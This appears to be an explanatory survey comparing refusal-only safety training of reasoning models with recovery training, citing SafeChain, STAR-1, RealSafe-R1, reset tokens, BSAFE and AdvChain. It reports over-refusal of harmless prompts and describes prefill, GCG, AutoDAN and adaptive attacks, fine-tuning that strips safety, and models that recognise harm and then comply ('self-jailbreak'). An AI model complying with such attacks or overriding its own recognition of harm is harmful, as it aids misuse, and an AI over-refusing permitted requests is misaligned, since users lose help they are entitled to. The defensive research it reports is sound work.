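# Training reasoning models to recover from harmful reasoning, compared with training them only to refuse

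## How reasoning models are taught to refuse, and why one bad step can matter

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. Traces can run to thousands of words, and they help most in mathematics and programming, where a model can try an approach, find a mistake and go back. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of one such model, DeepSeek-R1, along with smaller "distilled" models that it had trained to imitate R1's output. Most experiments on the safety of reasoning traces start from the distilled models, because anyone can download and retrain them and their safety was weak to begin with. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the company rated the full model's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and acknowledged that users could trick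 it into producing dangerous content.

Developers use safety training to teach models to refuse requests for help with, for example, weapons or fraud. This training has more to cover in a reasoning trace than in a short chat reply, because a trace can begin well and end badly. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks how to hold a large event without alerting the police. R1's trace brings up legality more than once, but the answer then recommends using encrypted messaging and avoiding public promotion.

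Attackers commonly use jailbreaks and prefills to make a model behave unsafely. A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request, for instance as role-play. A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's reasoning or reply, which the model must continue as if it had written it. Prefills work because a language model computes each new token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing within the model's own turn marks which words someone else wrote. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made four distilled models continue from 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, which cut their safety scores by 36% on average.

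In refusal-only training, every example response to a harmful request is a refusal, with or without safe reasoning before it. Recovery training puts a harmful or mistaken step into the reasoning or reply and trains the model to correct it. The dispute is about whether the harmful step is worth including.

### The training algorithms

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The trainer collects prompts with finished responses and adjusts the model's weights to make each token of each response more probable, given the tokens before it. This trains the model to imitate every sentence in the response equally, unless the trainer excludes some tokens from the training loss.

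Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. In the older version, developers fit a separate reward model to these judgments, then optimise the language model against it. Direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut, skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In safety data, the rejected response is often harmful. The training data then includes harmful text, but as an example to avoid, with no correction after it.

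Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores them. Each response then receives an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A(i) = (R(i) − mean(R)) / std(R)

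The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO therefore cannot reward the good parts of a trace and penalise the bad parts.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, revised the algorithm. It gives improbable tokens more room to gain probability, drops the penalty for straying from the starting model, and weights tokens equally so that long responses count for more. It also discards any prompt on which all the attempts succeed or all fail, because every reward then equals the group's mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. With these and some smaller changes, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 30 to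 50. In safety work, the reward usually comes from a judge model that scores the final answer. The method is outcome-only reinforcement learning if this is the only reward and nobody deliberately supplies a harmful step.

### Benchmarks and scores

Five test sets recur in the experiments:

- StrongREJECT: 313 plainly harmful requests, which researchers often combine with jailbreak techniques or prefills.
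- HarmBench: direct harmful requests of many kinds.
- WildJailbreak: jailbreak prompts that language models generated from tactics seen in real users' conversations, with harmless look-alikes.
- Fortress: adversarial prompts about national-security and public-safety risks, with harmless counterparts.
- XSTest: 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 that really are unsafe, for measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

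Papers report either an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer, or a safety score, which is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge rates safe. The judge is nearly always another model, and scores from different papers are hard to compare. Before any safety training, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model scores 43% on StrongREJECT in one paper and 68% in two others, even though two of the three papers used judges from the same family, Meta's Llama-Guard. That 25-point gap is larger than many of the gains reported for new methods, so only comparisons within one paper are very informative.

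### The refusal-only baselines

The simplest form of refusal-only training pairs each harmful question with the same one-line reasoning trace and a refusal. In DirectRefusal, a dataset Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built for *Safety Tax*, the trace is "I should not answer this question!"

The other baselines keep a full reasoning trace. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drew 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless, and had the 70-billion-parameter distilled model answer each one five times. It kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard judged all five responses safe, then picked one of the five at random, which left 40,000 examples. This filter removed every prompt that the model sometimes answered unsafely. Those are the prompts where training would be most useful, so losing them may partly explain why the gains were modest. Training on SafeChain raised the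 7-billion-parameter distilled model's score from 36% to 53% on StrongREJECT and from 50% to 61% on WildJailbreak. Training on the same prompts with answers from GPT-3.5 and no long reasoning raised both scores above 95%, but lowered the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, from 39% to 15%. Training on SafeChain left the coding score unchanged.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a small, strictly filtered dataset. They gathered about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving about 41,000. For each instruction, they gave DeepSeek-R1 a written safety policy for the relevant category of harm and recorded its reasoning trace and answer. GPT-4o then graded every example for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples earned full marks on all three, and the team selected 1,000 of these for variety.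 Training on them for five epochs (passes through the data) raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over four safety tests from 45% to 93%, while training on the full SafeChain set gave 71%. The traces contributed to the gain, since the same model reached only 79% when trained on the answers alone.

Zhang and colleagues used more data and a simpler instruction. They told DeepSeek-R1 to look for legal or ethical risks while thinking and to refuse outright if it found a clear one. They had tried giving it written policies, as STAR-1 does, but R1 sometimes reasoned that an unsafe request belonged in a more lenient category. After they removed responses without an explicit refusal, 15,000 traces remained for training RealSafe-R1, 10,000 for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks. On StrongREJECT, where they scored compliance from 0 to 1, the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from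 0.25 to 0.00 on plain requests and from 0.73 to 0.27 under PAIR, an automated method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get the model to comply.

These are strong baselines, but they tend to over-refuse, meaning that they turn down harmless requests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the largest model fully refused 19% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 5%, while the 7-billion-parameter model went from 8% to 89%. They call the increase slight, which fits the largest model but not the 7-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues found milder over-refusal and added to the training data up to 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, each with a helpful answer. The share of harmless prompts that their models did not refuse rose from 69% to 78%, while average safety fell from 94% to 90%.

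Researchers at first worried more about lost reasoning ability. In March 2025, Huang and colleagues trained three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 examples, either from DirectRefusal or from the harmful part of SafeChain. They then measured the share of harmful answers to 1,000 test questions and the models' accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Starting model | Safety training | Harmful answers | GPQA accuracy |
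|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | none | 60.4% | 58.6% |
| s1.1 | DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 35.4% |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | 30.8% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek distilled | none | 50.7% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek distilled | DirectRefusal | 6.3% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek distilled | SafeChain | 42.1% | 54.5% |
| LIMO | none | 29.5% | 49.5% |
| LIMO | DirectRefusal | 1.2% | 34.9% |
| LIMO | SafeChain | 30.5% | 41.4% |

Training on direct refusals gave near-complete safety on these questions but lowered accuracy by 15 to 23 points. SafeChain lowered accuracy less, but it also improved safety less, and on LIMO it didn't improve safety at all. Huang and colleagues named this trade-off the safety tax and suggested that it might be unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Later results suggest that this was too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues also used 1,000 examples and five epochs, but with a fifth of the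 learning rate, and reasoning accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 points across five models. Zhang and colleagues found almost no loss. Both groups trained distilled models on traces from R1 itself, which are close to the text those models already produce. The size of the safety tax seems to depend a good deal on the data and the training settings.

### None, incidental and deliberate exposure

Exposure here means the presence of harmful steps in what a model trains on or has to continue from. It comes in three grades.

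DirectRefusal, SafeChain, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 are all meant to train the model without exposing it to harmful reasoning. Their filters bring that exposure close to zero, though how close is uncertain. Llama-Guard agreed with human labels on 88% of the responses in Jiang and colleagues' own check, so some harmful sentences probably remain in SafeChain's 40,000 traces. RealSafe-R1's filter checked only for an explicit refusal, so a trace with harmful reasoning before the refusal could have stayed in.

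Reinforcement learning incidentally exposes a model to its own unsafe answers. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a harmful prompt, and the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. If all sixteen answers are safe, the advantages are all zero, so the model learns from the prompt only when at least one attempt has failed. Outcome-only reinforcement learning therefore depends on unsafe answers, even though nobody writes them for training.

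Some successful attempts will also contain harmful reasoning. Jiang and colleagues used Llama-Guard to judge the R1 family's traces and answers separately. On StrongREJECT, 22% of responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer and 35% were unsafe in both, so roughly two in five unsafe traces still ended safely. On WildJailbreak, fewer than one in five did. When such a response earns a positive advantage, the update makes the whole trace more probable, including both the harmful reasoning and the recovery. These examples also become rarer as training continues. In mathematics, *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts with only correct attempts kept rising, and a model that seldom reasons harmfully will likewise have few of its own mistakes to learn from.

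In deliberate exposure, the trainer supplies the harmful step, either by writing it into a training trace or by using it as a prefill that the model must recover from.

The grades affect how to interpret the experiments. A recovery method that beats SafeChain may do so because of exposure to harmful reasoning, better data or a different algorithm. Beating outcome-only reinforcement learning on the same prompts gives clearer evidence, but only about how much supplied harmful steps add to those the model already produces on its own.

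### Why imitating perfect traces might not be enough

The main argument for exposure predates language models and comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert's recorded actions. The records cover only the situations that the expert got into. A learner that drifts towards the edge of the road may therefore have no example to copy, and is likely to err again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how these errors can compound. If the learner errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations, then over T steps it can make up to about T²ε mistakes in expectation. Some problems reach that bound, so doubling the number of steps can quadruple the expected mistakes.

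Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, records the situations it reaches, asks the expert what to do in each, and adds those answers to the training data. After enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. If a mistake can't be repaired, u can grow with T and the benefit disappears.

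The same argument applies to safety training. A dataset of clean refusals covers only the situations a model reaches when it never errs, so it doesn't include a trace that has already begun to plan a fraud. *AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for reasoning models and reports that some traces drift gradually from safe analysis into harmful content.

A small calculation, purely as an illustration, shows how much could be at stake. Let e be the slip rate, the chance that a safe line of reasoning turns harmful at the next step, and r the recovery rate, the chance that a harmful one turns safe again. If p(t) is the probability that the reasoning is harmful after t steps, then

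p(t+1) = p(t)(1 − r) + (1 − p(t))e

The first term is the chance that the reasoning was harmful and failed to recover, and the second is the chance that it was safe and slipped. If a 20-step trace starts out safe and the slip rate is 2% per step, the chance of ending in harmful reasoning is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, without recovery. With a recovery rate of 30% per step, it is about 6%. Longer traces barely raise that figure, because p(t) settles at e/(e + r), which is 6.25%. Without recovery, the chance rises to 55% at 40 steps. Going from 20 to 40 steps also raises the expected number of harmful steps from 3.7 to 12.8 without recovery, but only from 1.1 to 2.4 with it, which is the pattern that Ross and colleagues describe.

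The same formula also supports the best counterargument for refusal-only training. A slip rate of 0.32% with no recovery gives the same 6% after 20 steps. If clean examples can make slips six times rarer, the model doesn't need recovery on ordinary prompts, and STAR-1's scores suggest that clean examples can be very effective.

With a prefill, the trace begins harmful (p(0) = 1), and without recovery it stays harmful whatever the slip rate. With a recovery rate of 30%, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 20% after five steps and 8% after ten. The formula therefore predicts that recovery training will help most against prefills and least on plain requests that a model already refuses.

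Real models break the formula's assumptions, which weakens the argument somewhat. Their recovery rate is above zero even before recovery training, as the two in five traces above show. Under the formula, with constant rates and a safe start, a longer trace can only be more dangerous. Yet when Jiang and colleagues forced the distilled models to keep thinking, safety scores rose in every case, including from 51% to 76% on StrongREJECT for the 32-billion-parameter model. The method sometimes inserts the word "Wait" when a model would otherwise stop, which may itself raise the recovery rate. Also, DAgger corrects the learner's own mistakes, while much recovery training uses harmful steps written by another model or a human, which may not resemble any mistake the trained model would make.

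### Who can supply a prefill

Prefills are a threat only where someone can insert them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can, because they control all the text the model reads, including the start of its trace. Commercial services differ, and some have changed their policies. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefilling to control format and tone. Anthropic says a request that prefills Claude Fable 5.2's reply now returns an error, as it did on Fable 5.1. The company's current interface reference, *Create a Message*, still describes prefills for models that support them. It makes one exception for models that do not, which is that after certain refusals a customer may retry on another model with the partial text the first model produced.

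DeepSeek allows more. Its *Chat Completions API* describes a beta feature that lets customers set the opening of the answer and, in thinking mode, supply the reasoning as well. LiteLLM is a software library that connects to many providers, and its documentation page *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists Mistral and Anthropic as also supporting prefills. The newest Claude models no longer do.

On a service that rejects prefills, recovery training is useful only if it helps against jailbreaks or against harmful reasoning that the model drifts into on its own. Users of an open-weight model can prefill it, but they can also retrain it, and DeepSeek warned in *DeepSeek-R1* that further fine-tuning could undo the model's built-in protections. Recovery training can prevent prefilling, the easiest attack on an open model, but users can still remove the protections through fine-tuning, which takes more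 work.

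## The first recovery training, in chat models without reasoning traces

Recovery training began in 2024 with ordinary chat models, which answer without writing out their reasoning first. A chat model that has begun a harmful reply tends to finish it, and two research groups were working on this weakness. One group trained models to stop partway and refuse, while the other trained them to discard what they had written and start again. Researchers at Google later found ways to discard only the harmful part.

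### Shallow safety alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. They call this "shallow safety alignment".

Their first piece of evidence comes from HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to them with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The team then prefilled refusal phrases into the replies of the base version of the model, which has had no safety training. Its replies were harmful 69% of the time without a prefilled phrase, 16% with "I cannot", and 2% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Ordinary text contains few refusals that turn into help, so even a base model tends to keep refusing once its reply begins with a refusal. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making those opening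 words more probable.

To check whether real training takes this shortcut, the team had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers, then compared the chat and base models' predictions at each position in them. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for position k is

D(k) = Σ p_chat(w) · log( p_chat(w) / p_base(w) )

The sum is over every possible next token w, which both models predict from the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. The divergence is zero where the two models make identical predictions. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so the chat model predicted the rest of a harmful answer much as the base model did. Prefilling the chat models with longer openings of these answers raised the attack success rate from near zero to over 50%.

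The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product to zero by reducing only the first factor, which leaves a model that would always continue the harmful reply if someone else supplied the first token. Standard methods do little to prevent this. People who write example responses don't write ones that start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never generates the later tokens of a harmful reply, so it isn't penalized for what it would write there. Ross and colleagues described the same gap in imitation learning.

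Shallow alignment may also explain why fine-tuning removes safety so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 88% in six updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. In another test, they used a training objective that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's, and the attack succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 89% under ordinary fine-tuning.

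ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, gave the paper one of its three Outstanding Paper awards. In the conference version, the team says that shallow alignment explains various weaknesses, but not all.

### Safety recovery examples

The remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed is to train on replies that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. They call these safety recovery examples, and build them as follows:

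1. Collect 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal.
2. Each time an example comes up in training, choose a length k. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100.
3. Place the first k tokens of the harmful answer at the start of the model's reply.
4. Train the model to produce the refusal from that point, applying the loss only to the refusal's tokens.

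The refusal can interrupt the harmful text in the middle of a sentence. The result isn't coherent English, and the team points out that human writers and models are both unlikely to produce such text on their own. To keep the model useful, they mixed in harmless instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca, paired with the model's own original answers. The full loss is

0.2 × [−log p(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + 0.8 × [−log p(original answer | harmless request)]

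They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat and attacked the model before and after. Besides prefills, they used two attacks that don't write any of the reply. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) searches for a string of characters that makes a compliant opening more probable when added to the request. The decoding attack samples replies under many randomness settings until one is harmful.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
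|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Decoding settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model also diverged more from the base model later in harmful answers, as the team had intended.

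The model had trained on prefills of every length used in the test, so its near-complete success against them is the least surprising result. The gains against GCG and the decoding attack are sometimes smaller, but they show that the training helped against attacks it didn't include.

The team notes that Meta's safety training pipeline isn't public, so they couldn't include recovery examples from the start and instead fine-tuned a model that already refused well. The experiment therefore shows that recovery examples can deepen existing safety training, but not how well they would work in a model without any. Half the examples had no harmful opening, so the before-and-after comparison also includes the effect of some extra training on plain refusals. That probably explains little of the improvement against prefills, because plain refusals train only the start of a response, but it could explain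 more of the improvement against GCG.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, later took a Gemma-2-9B model trained with this method and tested it on much longer prefills. After 500 tokens of harmful text, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four sets of requests, while the original model refused at most 1.3% of the time. If the training openings stopped at 100 tokens, as they did for Llama-2, the model still refused about half the time at five times that depth. That is substantial generalisation, though the paper presents it as a failure to generalise.

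Their other results are less favourable. AutoDAN, an attack that uses a language model to rewrite hand-made jailbreak prompts, succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained Gemma and 92% against the original. After fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca instructions, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate with a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their model lost less of its safety than the original did under harmless fine-tuning, but that advantage may not extend to long prefills.

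Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also got high refusal rates without any recovery training. Partway through a reply, they re-inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. After a 500-token prefill, the original Gemma then refused 79% to 94% of the time. It seems the model could already detect that the text was harmful and mainly needed a cue to refuse.

Safety training in newer models can still be shallow. One test in *ShallowDefend* (2026) forces a model to commit to refusing, then prefills the start of a harmful reply. A handful of prefilled tokens removed most of the safety from Llama and Qwen3 models that hadn't had the paper's own training. That training made Llama considerably more resistant, but Qwen3 only slightly more so. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary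 for robust defences but not sufficient.

### The reset token

A model trained on recovery examples stops partway through a harmful reply, but the user has already seen the opening. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with a special reset token. When the model detects that its partial reply is unsafe, it produces the token and writes a new reply. The software then deletes everything up to and including the token, so the user gets only the new reply. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes, which may help it identify what to avoid. The team reasoned that judging a partly written reply may be easier for a model than preventing every bad reply in advance.

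For safety data, they used pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. They kept only pairs in which Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labeled the preferred reply safe and the rejected one unsafe. This filter removed about 90% of the data, leaving 1,367 pairs. They added 12,260 pairs of general conversation. An even mix of safety and general data had made early models less helpful without making them meaningfully safer.

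Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the team cut the unsafe reply at random points until the classifier judged the opening unsafe, then minimised

−log p(reset token + safe reply | request + unsafe opening) − log p(safe reply | request)

The unsafe opening appears only as context. The loss on its words is masked, so the model is not trained to produce them. Peng and colleagues later did the same with counter-aligned prefills, which are openings that steer a reasoning model toward the wrong response.

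The second stage was direct preference optimisation on two kinds of response pair. In the first, the preferred response was an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe reply, and the rejected response continued the same opening into a full unsafe reply. The shared opening's contribution to the loss cancels out, so the training acts only on what comes next. In the second, which discouraged needless resets, the preferred response was a safe reply, and the rejected response started safely, reset, and then turned unsafe.

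Zhang, Chi and colleagues started from base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B because the chat versions had already been through heavy safety training. They compared each model trained with resets to a baseline trained on the same data without them. The baseline's training also included the unsafe replies, but only as rejected answers in preference training. This comparison is cleaner than Qi and colleagues' before-and-after test, and it tests more directly whether practising a correction adds anything to training on harmful text as an example to avoid.

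On 1,033 harmful prompts, the share of unsafe replies fell from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma and from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama. Helpfulness scores dropped slightly for Gemma and rose slightly for Llama. When the team sampled ten replies per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one unsafe reply fell from over 80% to 39% for Gemma and from 66% to 16% for Llama.

Supervised training on the corrections did little by itself. After that stage, Llama reset on 0.2% of the harmful prompts and was unsafe on 4.8%. After preference training, it reset on 50% of them. The baseline gave unsafe replies only about a tenth as often, so many of these resets must have been false alarms. In one example, the model reset after writing only "Sure". Resets added about a second of waiting on harmful prompts, and the models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

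Some of the gain doesn't seem to depend on resetting. When the team made the reset token much less probable, the Llama model's unsafe rate doubled to about 3%, which was still below the baseline's 5.2%.

#### Attackers who know about the token

The team then assumed an attacker who had full access to the model's weights and wanted to get harmful text from a commercial service running the same model. The attacker could not type the reset token or change its probability directly, but could otherwise design the prompt with the token in mind.

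They built an adaptive version of GCG for this purpose. It searches for a string that makes a harmful reply probable while keeping the chance of a reset below about 0.7% at every position. If the model starts the harmful reply and then resets anyway, the attack adds the text before the reset to its target and searches again. The attack ran for up to an hour per prompt on an H100, roughly four times the usual compute for GCG.

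| Attack success rate | Gemma baseline | Gemma with reset | Llama baseline | Llama with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Adaptive GCG | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

The adaptive attack cut resets to 37% of Llama's replies, from 69% under ordinary GCG, but raised the attack success rate only from 16.5% to 21%. Against Gemma, it succeeded less often than ordinary GCG.

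AutoDAN was more effective, although it was not designed to defeat resets. Llama reset on 84.5% of AutoDAN prompts, but the attack still succeeded on 37%. Only 15.5% of the prompts produced no reset, so on at least 21.5% the model reset and then wrote something unsafe. A service could prevent this by returning a fixed refusal after every reset, as Zhang, Chi and colleagues suggest, but it would then refuse harmless requests whenever the model reset by mistake. The team concludes that none of the models they tested is adequately robust to jailbreaks.

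### Going back part of the way

Restarting makes sense when the whole request is harmful, but it discards good work when a model has written several pages of code and then adds one offensive comment. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models to return to a chosen point. The model produces a backtrack token, copies out the harmful passage so that the software can identify what to remove, produces a replace token, and then writes a substitute and continues. Each safety policy has its own pair of tokens, so an operator can make corrections under one policy, such as medical advice, more or less likely without affecting corrections under the others.

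Gemma 2 27B wrote the training data, which consists of 128,000 questions and answers with harmful passages and their corrections. The objective includes the harmful passage, unlike the masked losses above, because the model has to copy it.

The team tested Gemma 2 9B on 100 replies that began well and then turned toxic. The ordinary chat model continued harmfully in 52% of cases, a model trained to reset in 45%, and BSAFE in 9%. The test favours BSAFE because the team wrote it to match the kind of error that BSAFE corrects. The team also attributes the reset method to Qi and colleagues, who trained refusals without a reset token, so it's unclear how well the 45% represents Zhang, Chi and colleagues' method. BSAFE also cut the rate of harmful answers to HEx-PHI requests from 61% to 6%, but that comparison didn't include a reset model.

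Sel, Li and colleagues also tested Qi and colleagues' idea of protecting the first few tokens during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, a model protected this way gave harmful replies to 5% of direct HEx-PHI requests, but to 80% when the attacker added a prefill. Protecting the positions where the model was likely to backtrack kept the harmful reply rate with a prefill to 8%.

Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, removed the copying step. Their model outputs the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete, and the software removes those tokens from what the user sees. The team also changed the training data, because answers from a model trained on the original BSAFE data won only 28% of comparisons against the ordinary chat model's. To make the new data, BSAFE+, they insert a harmful passage into a good answer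 written by the model they are training, and use the original text as the correct continuation. A model trained on this data won 49% of comparisons.

After supervised training on 300,000 such examples, the model practises on its own replies through GRPO. Another language model acts as a critic and assigns the reward:

- +1 for a reply with no violation, or for a violation that the model removes and follows with safe, useful text
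- −0.2 for removing a real violation but continuing badly
- −0.5 for backtracking when nothing was wrong
- −1 for leaving a violation in place

Like DAgger, this method trains the model on its own mistakes. The team compared it with several alternatives, including circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal activity when it is about to produce harmful text. They tested two Gemma 2 and three Llama 3 models, and the ranges below cover all five.

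| Training | Attack success, harmful text inserted mid-reply | Attack success, plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| Circuit breakers | 13–18% | 17–21% |
| BSAFE+ (supervised only) | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| Reinforcement learning with backtracking feedback | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Supervised training on errors inserted by others was enough for the model to handle such errors. Practising on its own errors didn't improve this further, but it cut failures on plain requests from around 15% to 1 or 2%. This suggests that a model learns to correct the kind of mistake it has practised on, and that mistakes written by others are an imperfect substitute for its own. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed the same, but none of these tests measures over-refusal.

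Sel, Keshava and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also made the models less likely to produce violations in the first place, but one of their own tests gives this little support. When they blocked the backtracking tokens, attack success rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the 22% for the model trained without backtracking. The training therefore seems to have raised the recovery rate much more than it lowered the slip rate. This may be partly because a model gets the same +1 reward whether it avoids a violation or corrects one.

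They also report strong results against GCG, with attack success rates of 4.7% on AdvBench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI. Both stayed the same under Zhang, Chi and colleagues' adaptive version. But the size of the improvement is uncertain. The four attack success rates listed for the ordinary chat model, two for GCG and two for the decoding attack, are identical to those Qi and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which isn't one of the five models in the main comparison. The tables also don't include a model trained with the reset token. The most direct comparison with an earlier method is on plain harmful requests, where models trained on the same data with BSAFE's copy-and-replace format had attack success rates of 17% to 22%.

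### What a reasoning trace adds

With these methods, a chat model can correct itself only by refusing in the middle of a sentence or producing a command for the software. It has no room to work out what went wrong before it continues. A reasoning model can notice in its reasoning that a plan would help someone commit fraud, explain why, and choose a different response before it answers. It can also decide that a request that first looked dangerous is harmless, and then answer it.

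Peng and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model to compare the reset token, correction inside the trace, and DAPO without any supplied harmful reasoning. The figures are safety scores, so higher is better.

| Training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT with harmful prefill | WildJailbreak | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 68.9% |
| Reset token | 84.4% | 67.5% | 74.0% | 78.5% |
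| Correction inside the trace | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 86.8% |

The reset token did better than DAPO on jailbreaks but worse on direct requests and on prefills, where it had been strongest in chat models. Part of the difference may come from the algorithm, because Peng and colleagues trained the reset model with supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs but used reinforcement learning for the other two. DAPO's 96.8% also suggests that reinforcement learning without backtracking can work much better than it did in Sel, Keshava and colleagues' tests, where it barely improved on the ordinary chat model.

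Correcting harmful reasoning inside the trace protects the user-facing answer without a special token or software to delete text. The harmful reasoning before the correction stays in the trace, so anyone who can read the trace can still see it.

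## AdvChain: supervised training on written temptations and corrections

The simplest way to train a reasoning model to correct itself inside its trace is to have it imitate written traces that contain a mistake and its correction. AdvChain, which Zhu and colleagues released in September 2025 and published at ICLR 2026, does this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. It needs no reward, special token or software that deletes text. The harmful requests and most of the reasoning come from STAR-1, the refusal-only dataset, so comparing AdvChain with STAR-1 comes fairly close to testing the effect of adding harmful steps to clean traces.

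### The snowball effect

Zhu and colleagues first studied how reasoning traces become harmful. They gave harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak to the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, with and without STAR-1 training. They split each trace into steps at the blank lines, and GPT-4o scored each step separately from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). They kept only the traces whose opening steps scored 2 or less and whose final answer Llama Guard 3 judged harmful. Because traces differ in length, they expressed each step's position as a fraction of its trace and averaged the scores at each position.

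The averages often started below 1.5 and often passed 4 by the final steps. The team calls this the snowball effect, in which a small deviation grows as the model builds on it, until the trace ends with the model complying.

The reverse happened with harmless prompts. GPT-4o scored each reasoning step for helpfulness, from 1 (refuses or stops reasoning) to 5 (actively helps), and the team kept traces that began at 4 or above but ended in a refusal. The average score started above 4.5 and often fell below 2 in the second half, as a passing doubt about whether the request broke some rule turned into a refusal.

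These curves average only traces that the team selected for starting safe and ending harmful, so the average had to rise. Because the selection leaves out every trace that slipped and came back, the curves give neither a slip rate nor a recovery rate. They also can't show that the harm builds up gradually. If every trace jumped from 1 to 5 in a single step at a random point, the average over many traces would still climb in a straight line from 1 to 5.

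In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give better evidence of how often this happens. They gave reasoning models 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, used Llama-Guard to judge the answers, and had another language model check whether the reasoning model had explicitly recognised the risk early in each trace. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had recognised the harm and then overridden its own judgment, which they call self-jailbreak. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%. In the remaining cases, the model never noticed the harm.

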